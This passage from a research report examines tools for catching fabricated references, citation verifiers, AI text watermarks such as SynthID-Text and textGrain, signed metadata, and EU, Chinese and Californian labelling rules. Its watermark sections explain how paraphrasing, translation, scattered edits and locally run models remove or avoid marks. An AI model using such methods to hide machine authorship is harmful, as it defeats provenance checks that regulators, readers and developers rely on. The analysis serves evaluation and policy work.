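The figures in these rows hold only if each tool's error rates stay the same on other documents, which is doubtful for the last two because their test was so small. But the formula shows that reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags far more than catching the last few fabrications does. If the hypothetical checker wrongly flagged 0.1% of sound references instead of 1%, 58% of its flags would be right.

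The base rate matters just as much. At SSRN's rate of 1.91%, about 66% of the hypothetical checker's flags would be correct. A checker is therefore much more useful to a journalist who already suspects a report than to an agency that screens everything it receives.

Xu and colleagues' software raised very few false alarms because it searched Google Scholar and the open web before flagging a reference. Out of 2.2 million references in conference papers, it flagged 2,530, of which 739 (29%) were invalid. Sixteen research assistants took about a month to establish this. The researchers also checked 400 of the references that the software had accepted and found no errors, but a sample that small is consistent with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, which would be some 16,000 missed references.

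### Models that correct their own references

A model can also check its own references and replace those that fail. Rao and colleagues gave three web-searching models a tool called urlhealth, which tests whether a web address works and whether an archive has a copy. Across 435 questions, the share of cited addresses that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify 10–20% of addresses, mostly because websites block automated visits. In a preliminary test, the smaller GPT-5-nano kept proposing addresses the tool had already rejected, and 7.5% of its final addresses were still bad.

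In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for full references. Only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. The researchers then fetched each paper's official record with a lookup tool and had the model revise its reference to match. This raised the share of entirely correct references to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been right. When two of the models searched, looked up and corrected in a single process, they introduced errors into 4.8% of those details.

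The comparison probably makes the two-stage method look better than it is. Its lookup seems to have started from the paper's address or DOI in the test data, which the single-stage models had to find. All the papers were real, so the experiment does not show what happens when a model starts from an invented one. In 14 cases a model had given the details of a different paper, and the two-stage method fully corrected only two of them.

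### Why grey literature is harder to check

These tests used mostly academic references. Reports and web pages seldom have DOIs, and consultancies shorten their endnotes so much that GPTZero could not trace 12 of the 45 in KPMG's customer service report.

The indexes are also built for journals and conferences. Of the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged, 490 were to websites, blogs and other non-academic sources. An audit of scientific papers can leave out such sources, as Zhao and colleagues' did, but a checker that ignored them in a guidance note might skip most of the note's references.

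Web pages also move or disappear. Rao and colleagues cite earlier findings that more than 70% of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* no longer work and that a quarter of web pages from 2013–2023 are gone. In their own tests, 17.4% of the addresses that Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited on healthcare did not work.

Phantom entries may lead a checker to accept a work that exists only in other papers' bibliographies. Xu and colleagues found a supposed 2018 article on using thermal maps to detect hardware tampering that is listed in Google Scholar but does not appear in the journal's archive. A checker should therefore count an index entry as evidence only if it leads to the document itself.

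### Whether the source supports the claim

None of these checks would catch a correct reference to a source that does not support the claim. Newer tools test for this by comparing the claim with the text of the source. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool that finds each sentence with a citation, downloads the cited work, looks for the relevant passage and has a language model judge whether it supports the sentence. The tool takes about 11 minutes to check a typical paper. On eight manuscripts, its verdict matched a human annotator's 71% of the time. In most of the disagreements, the tool was more cautious, rating a claim partially supported when the annotator rated it supported.

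The tool obtained the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references, and only 35% of those in biomedicine. More than half of the works it could not obtain had no free copy anywhere. Consultancies usually publish their reports for free, so a tool that checks whether sources support the claims might find more of the sources cited in a guidance note, if the endnotes identify them.

In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), Leung, Lumer and colleagues at PwC in the United States tested only the step of judging whether a source supports a claim. They collected 624 pairs of claims and web sources and planted errors in many of the claims. One claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a textbook that defines it as an infinite one, so the source was relevant but did not support the claim. The eight models scored between 0.65 and 0.75 out of 1 on a measure that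 combines the share of supported claims a model accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. The differences between models were within the margin of error, although the most expensive cost about 50 times as much as the cheapest.

A simple rule can catch some of the mistakes a language model makes when checking figures. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines numbers in papers written by AI research agents. A language model accepted 19 of 53 claims that did not trace back to their stated source. A second, rule-based checker compared each claim's wording with the labels in the underlying results, which helps to tell a mean from a standard deviation. Of the 52 claims that both accepted, 51 were sound, but together they accepted only 54% of the sound claims. A firm could use both checkers to clear about half of its figures and have a person check the rest.

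### Whether the source is still valid

Checking for stale citations requires records of what has happened to a work since publication. The best-developed source for research papers is the Retraction Watch database, which Crossref acquired in 2023 and made free to use. A program can match the DOIs in a reference list against it and report when and why each paper was retracted. Badalova and Mayr list no such check among the features of the five tools they compared.

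Lawyers have commercial citators, but there is no equally complete tool for clinical guidelines. The United States used to run a public database, the National Guideline Clearinghouse, that removed guidelines once they were too old, but it closed in 2018 when its funding ended. A writer now usually has to check the issuer's website for a notice of withdrawal or replacement.

A status check is also valid only on the day somebody runs it. An organisation that keeps guidance online for years would have to repeat the check, and a person would have to decide whether an old source is cited for a good reason.

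### What publishers, courts and agencies require

The strictest rules are in science. According to Kim and colleagues, ICLR, a large machine learning conference, ran an automated checker on submissions for its 2026 meeting, rejected papers with confirmed fabrications, and reported a significant rate of false alarms. Badalova and Mayr cite a report in *Nature* that researchers who use hallucinated references face a ban from arXiv. Penalties this severe make the base-rate problem a question of fairness to authors. Kim and colleagues describe every flag as an accusation against a named author and recommend that a person review each one.

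Newfoundland's procurement rules are weaker than the American court rules on verifying authorities, because a firm could disclose its AI use and still deliver a report with invented sources.

Nobody seems to have measured whether any of these rules reduces false references. New court cases fell during 2026, but the models also improved, so the rules may not be the cause. A before-and-after comparison at a single conference would have the same weakness. It would be better to compare conferences that screen references with similar ones that do not.

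Xu and colleagues surveyed 94 researchers, of whom 41.5% admitted to pasting in references without checking them. The survey also found that 76.7% of reviewers did not examine references thoroughly. About 70% strongly supported automated checks.

### Identifiers and version records for reports

Much of the difficulty with grey literature would disappear if reports had persistent identifiers, such as DOIs, which stay the same when a document moves. An organisation registers a DOI with the document's title, authors and current address. If the file later moves, the organisation updates the address and old citations still work. Some publishers of reports, such as the OECD, already do this. Mocan and colleagues obtained the full text of 93% of references that had an identifier and 45% of those without one, though this may be partly because works with identifiers are more often free online.

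Version records would help readers find corrections. arXiv keeps every version of a paper under a numbered address, so a reader who finds the withdrawn 17% figure in the first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* can see that a second version replaced it. Deloitte's Australian report also exists in two versions. If each had its own identifier and the first pointed to the second, anyone following a citation of the July report would learn about the September corrections.

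A writer can save a copy of a web page that nobody registers. Perma.cc, a service that started at Harvard's law library, stores the page as it looked when the writer cited it and gives it a permanent address. The copy protects against dead links and lets a reader check whether the page ever supported the claim.

An identifier does not make a report accurate, and firms have little reason to register marketing material. But clients could require consultants to deliver a list of sources with the address and a saved copy of each. Consultants could not save copies of invented books, and officials could check the sources without the searching that the KPMG endnotes required.

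## Tools that record where a text came from

A list of saved sources lets an official check a report's claims, but it does not show who or what wrote the report. AI companies now record this by putting a watermark, a statistical pattern, into the wording of generated text and by attaching signed information to generated files. Either method can show that a machine probably had a part in a document, but not whether the document is true.

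Provenance tools can't show whether a text is accurate. The retracted article based on a forged cheetah fossil came out long before ChatGPT, so a perfect tool would correctly identify it as human work. Deloitte's summary of the Amato case was both machine-edited and wrong, but a machine-made text can also be accurate. If a health agency has the chatbot Claude translate a sound German guideline into English, the translation will carry a watermark because Claude chooses every word, as Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains.

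### How a watermark works

A language model usually has several acceptable options for the next token and picks one using a random number. A watermark uses a secret key to influence these choices.

*A Watermark for Large Language Models*, a 2023 paper, describes the simplest scheme. Before each token, the software uses the key and the preceding token to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists. It slightly raises the scores of the green tokens so the model picks them more often. The lists change at every position, so the text does not favour any particular word and reads normally. Anyone with the key can regenerate the lists and count the green tokens.

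The test compares that count with the count expected by chance:

z = (G − γT) / √(T × γ × (1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens in the passage, G the number that are green, and γ the share of the vocabulary on the green list. Suppose that γ is one half and that the watermark raises the green share of the text to 60%:

| | 50 tokens | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Green tokens expected without a watermark | 25 | 250 |
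| Green tokens found | 30 | 300 |
| z | 1.41 | 4.47 |

About 8% of unwatermarked passages would score 1.41 or more, so the short passage's score is very weak evidence of a watermark. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) considers a threshold of 4, which about three in 100,000 unwatermarked texts would exceed. The long passage scores above it. Both passages have the same share of green tokens, but z grows with the square root of the length. At a 60% green share, a passage needs 400 tokens, or about 300 words, to reach 4.

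The watermark also works only where the model has a choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can follow "Principia". A genuine reference is similar, since its author, title and year each have one right value. An invented reference gives the model more choice, but may be only about 40 tokens long. Watermarks are therefore poorly suited to documents where a person wrote the text and a model supplied only the references, as seems to have happened with many of the conference papers that GPTZero searched.

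### Results for SynthID-Text and textGrain

Google has used a watermark called SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude. To choose each token, the software draws several candidates, scores them using a key and the preceding tokens, and runs a knockout tournament in which the higher score wins. The detector averages the scores of the tokens in a text, and this average should be higher than usual if the watermark is present. In the version the companies report using, the watermark does not change how likely a single response is to contain any given wording.

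Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested the public SynthID-Text software on two downloadable models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They generated answers to 500 questions with and without the watermark and set the detector to flag 1% of the unwatermarked ones. OpenAI has published figures for its own watermark, textGrain, also at a 1% target, which Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports:

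| Passage length | SynthID-Text, answers to questions | textGrain, psychology text |
|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens | 39% detected | About 80% detected |
| 400 tokens | 56–59% detected | About 95% detected |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the models and texts differ and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the scores instead of the trained detector that comes with the software. Detection of textGrain was also substantially lower on mathematics, which allows less freedom in word choice. On computer code, SynthID-Text detection was barely better than chance.

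Two comparisons do not support many users' fear that watermarks would make the writing worse. Nemecek and colleagues found that the watermark changed the prose no more than rerunning the model with a different random seed did. Google, in its own comparison of nearly 20 million live Gemini responses, found no difference in user ratings between watermarked and unwatermarked text.

#### Whether 1% means 1%

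The false-alarm rate may be higher than the companies intend. Watermark designers usually prove that a detector wrongly flags 1% of texts on average over all possible keys, but a company uses one key. *Are AI Watermarks Valid?* (Dao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. If nine keys in ten never flag human text and the tenth flags 10% of it, the average is 1%, but a company that draws the tenth key will wrongly flag ten times as many texts as it expects.

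The researchers tested 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks. Their reconstruction of textGrain had an average false positive rate near 1%, but the rate for some keys was well above that. The designers of Google's detector set its threshold using samples of unwatermarked text, so it can fail on text unlike those samples. On Python code, every key the researchers tried exceeded the 1% target. Statutes and hospital protocols also differ from ordinary web text, so a threshold set on web pages might fail on them too.

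A company can correct for an unlucky key by requiring stronger evidence before it flags a text, though the detector will then miss more watermarked text. If the company accepts a 0.5% chance of an unlucky key and a 0.5% false-alarm rate otherwise, it should flag a text only when the result would occur by chance less than once in 40,000 times (0.005 × 0.005). This correction does not work if the threshold is set from samples, as Google's appears to be.

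### Editing, paraphrase and translation

Editing weakens a watermark because each token's score depends on the tokens before it. In the green-list scheme, changing one token also invalidates the test for the next one. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, about 56% of positions (0.75²) keep their signal, and the score of the 500-token passage above falls from 4.47 to about 2.5, well below the threshold. In schemes that use four preceding tokens, as the public SynthID-Text software does by default, only about 24% of positions (0.75⁵) keep their signal. Rewriting only some paragraphs does less damage than scattered changes because the others keep their full signal.

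In published tests, OpenAI's detector identified only 17% of passages after a quarter of the words had changed. Paraphrasing the whole text does more damage. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) reports that paraphrasing removed the SynthID watermark from 58 of the 59 texts in which the detector had first found it. Translating the text with another tool also destroys the watermark, although a watermarked model adds its own mark to its translation.

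Many AI-generated documents never had a watermark. ChatGPT began marking text by default only in the European Union, in the weeks after 5 October 2026, so a consultant in Sydney may get unmarked text while a colleague in Berlin gets marked text. Customers who build their own software on OpenAI's models have to switch the watermark on. The watermarks described here are added by the software that chooses each token, so anyone who downloads a model and runs it with ordinary software produces unmarked text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that some supported Claude models may not mark text reliably when customers change the settings that control how randomly tokens are chosen.

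A missing watermark is therefore no evidence that a person wrote the text, and a detected one shows only that a particular company's model was probably involved. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Text detectors and word-frequency counts have the same limit.

### Who can run the test

A reader who doubts a guidance note usually can't check it for a watermark. OpenAI limits its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, citing missed watermarks and false alarms. Anthropic offers its detector to eligible bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers, media and independent researchers, and to some companies that must check their own output. Scott Aaronson, a former OpenAI researcher who proposed this kind of watermark in 2022, was "disappointed" at the lack of effective public tools (Byrne, 2026, *Despite the EU AI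 Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*).

Outsiders also struggle to confirm that a model is watermarked. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) applied a published test to a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked, and ten versions of the test found nothing. A redesigned test found a pattern that two unmarked Claude models lacked. The result was inconclusive because the model had refused 44% of the requests and the refusals were concentrated in certain conditions. After Anthropic began marking the other two models, one of them showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the watermark was the cause.

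An AI developer filtering a pretraining corpus can look for its own watermark, as Anthropic can for Claude's, but it would need other companies' detectors to find theirs. Nemecek and colleagues report that no shared detection service exists. Using more detectors also produces more false positives. If five detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of human-written pages independently, a developer who used all five would discard about 5% of those pages.

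Some watermark designs let anyone detect the mark without being able to forge it. Others can carry a short message, such as the model's version, which would record more about a text's origin. Google's published method has neither feature.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose records are called Content Credentials. The program that makes or edits a file writes a manifest, which contains a digital signature and statements about the file, such as which tool produced it and when. The signature depends on the same kind of certificates that secure websites and PDF signatures (C2PA, 2025). Software can check who signed the manifest and whether the file has changed since.

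Trust in the manifest depends on who signed it. A valid credential from a consultancy would show that the firm issued the report and let a reader tell the original from an altered copy, but it would not show that the firm had checked its footnotes. A manifest could also record the report's sources, but only if the firm entered them.

Images have better support than text. Anthropic attaches credentials to image formats such as PNG, JPEG and SVG, and its free file checker does not check text. Plain text has no place for hidden data, so programmers have devised other ways to attach a manifest. PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes three that the current specification allows:

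- invisible characters inserted into plain text
- a block of comments at the start of a structured text file
- a script or link in a web page

A publisher can also keep the manifest in a separate online store, which C2PA suggests for formats that cannot hold one. PDF files can hold a manifest, according to imgkey, a technical website. But a consultant who pastes a chatbot's answer into a word processor and exports the result as a PDF will usually create a file with no record of the chatbot.

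Copying often removes signed metadata. OpenAI warns users that this metadata can disappear when they upload, edit, convert or share a file, and taking a screenshot has the same effect. Invisible characters survive copying and pasting, but a program that cleans up text may delete them. Software that builds pretraining corpora keeps only the main text, so a file's signature will normally be lost before any model trains on the text. Signing reports would mainly help people who get the file from the issuer.

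### Records that model developers keep

Watermarks and credentials describe individual documents. Developers can also record what went into a corpus, which would help researchers trace a model's error to its source.

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and OpenAI publishes such summaries. The European Commission's template covers the main datasets, the names of the most heavily scraped websites and any synthetic data that the developer generated for training. A summary can therefore show that a developer collected text from a government website, but not whether that text included the July or the September version of Deloitte's report. Machine-written pages collected from the web count as web data, so the synthetic-data entry does not measure contamination. California's separate training-data disclosure law also covers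 whether developers use synthetic data and when they collected their datasets.

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with answers to standard questions about who made it, how they collected it and what they removed. If a datasheet also dated each web scan, researchers could work out whether a later withdrawal or correction could have reached the corpus. Some developers publish the corpus itself, so anyone can search it for a particular false reference. The leading commercial developers do not, so the test with Crawford's invented books would have to rely on models' answers.

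Common Crawl's old scans and the Wayback Machine record when software copied a page. If the copy dates from 2019, no chatbot wrote it. But archives of text from before 2022 contain old mistakes, including the scanning error that produced "vegetative electron microscopy", and they are poor sources of current professional knowledge. A corpus that ended in December 2021 would present *Casey* as good law, because the Supreme Court didn't overrule it until June 2022. Developers therefore have to keep adding new text, some of which is machine-written.

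### The law in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers, which supply AI systems, to mark generated content so that software can recognise it. Deployers, the organisations that use those systems, must disclose the use of AI in some of what they publish, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

The marking duty has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market from that date. Older systems had until 2 December, under an amendment to the Act known as the Digital Omnibus. The amendment did not change the date for deployers, who have also had to comply since August, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Fines for breaching the marking duty can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026). The duty does not apply to tools that only assist with standard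 editing or do not substantially alter the user's text.

The European Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice, which about 190 organisations have signed. Signatories can use watermarking as one way to comply, and they commit to providing detection. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, the code's drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, below which watermarking could harm the quality of the text. Nemecek and colleagues detected only 39% of 200-token SynthID-Text passages, so a provider may meet the code's standard and still be unable to identify most short texts.

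A study for the European Commission (2026) judged marking techniques by five criteria: how well they identify machine text, how well they withstand editing, how consistently they work, how easy they are to use, and whether one detector could serve all providers. The restricted detectors and separate keys are clear weaknesses on the last two criteria.

#### Whether an edited report needs a label

Deployers must disclose machine-generated text only if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Even then, they need not disclose it if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A consultancy report or guidance note that a person has edited will therefore usually need no visible label.

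The disclosure duty applies only to texts on certain subjects. Barnes & Thornburg, an American law firm, advises that ordinary marketing and one-to-one client communications do not automatically count as public interest text, but that public reports on consumer safety, public health or economic developments need a closer look. A report like KPMG's on customer service might be exempt, but a published hospital staffing plan would probably be covered. An internal hospital protocol would be exempt because the hospital does not publish it to inform the public.

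The exemption for reviewed text then covers most professional documents. Deloitte's Australian staff reviewed the chatbots' output and still missed the invented books. If the EU rule had applied, Deloitte could have argued that it had reviewed the text and accepted responsibility for it. The Act does not define how thorough a review must be, so regulators and courts will have to decide whether a quick read is enough.

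The provider's duty is separate from the firm's. If the consultant used a watermarked model, the text it generated will contain the mark even if the firm does not have to label it for readers, although editing may have made the mark undetectable.

#### China and California

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Providers must put visible labels on several kinds of generated content, including text from chatbots and writing tools, and hidden labels in file metadata. Online platforms must check uploads for the hidden labels, and users who post generated content must declare it. A provider may supply text without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling, but must then keep records for at least six months. The measures have no equivalent of the EU exemption for reviewed text.

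California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text, so it would not cover a text-only consultancy report, even one written by AI. It applies to providers with more than a million monthly users and requires them to offer a free detection tool. The legislature set its starting date as 2 August 2026, the same day as the EU rules.

### Whether labels would improve training data

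One objection to labels is that developers might use them to delete good text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that press officers who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format a human-written release could end up putting an AI mark on it. Anthropic replies that light proofreading may leave too few words chosen by Claude for the mark to be detected. In a translation, however, every word carries the mark. A filter that deleted marked text would remove accurate translated guidance, which may be the only version in some languages, and would keep the human-written article about the forged fossil. Developers could instead use the mark to limit the total share of machine text, which matters for model collapse, and check factual reliability separately.

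A second objection is that honest issuers will label their documents and careless ones will not. Suppose that 1,000 machine-drafted reports come equally from careful and careless firms. One in 100 of the careful firms' reports contains a false reference, compared with one in ten of the careless firms'. Suppose also that 80% of the careful firms' reports have labels, but only 10% of the careless firms' reports do:

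| Reports | Number | Number with a false reference | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 55 | 5.5% |
| Labelled | 450 | 9 | 2.0% |
| Unlabelled | 550 | 46 | 8.4% |

A developer who deleted the labelled reports would raise the share of remaining reports with false references from 5.5% to 8.4%. These figures are invented, but the share would rise whenever careful firms label more often than careless ones. Firms also have a commercial reason not to label. Uuk's newsletter cites Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge, who points to evidence that engagement drops significantly when people know that a machine generated what they are reading.

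The objection is weaker for watermarks that users cannot switch off. A consultant who pastes a model's answer into a report without reading it closely leaves the watermark intact, but checking and rewriting every paragraph will probably remove it. Among reports written with the same watermarked model, those that still carry the mark could therefore be the less carefully edited ones. Researchers could test this by comparing the reference lists of marked and unmarked reports, if the companies gave them access to the detectors. They would have to allow for people who hide a text's origin by paraphrasing it with another model, which can remove the watermark even if nobody has checked the sources.
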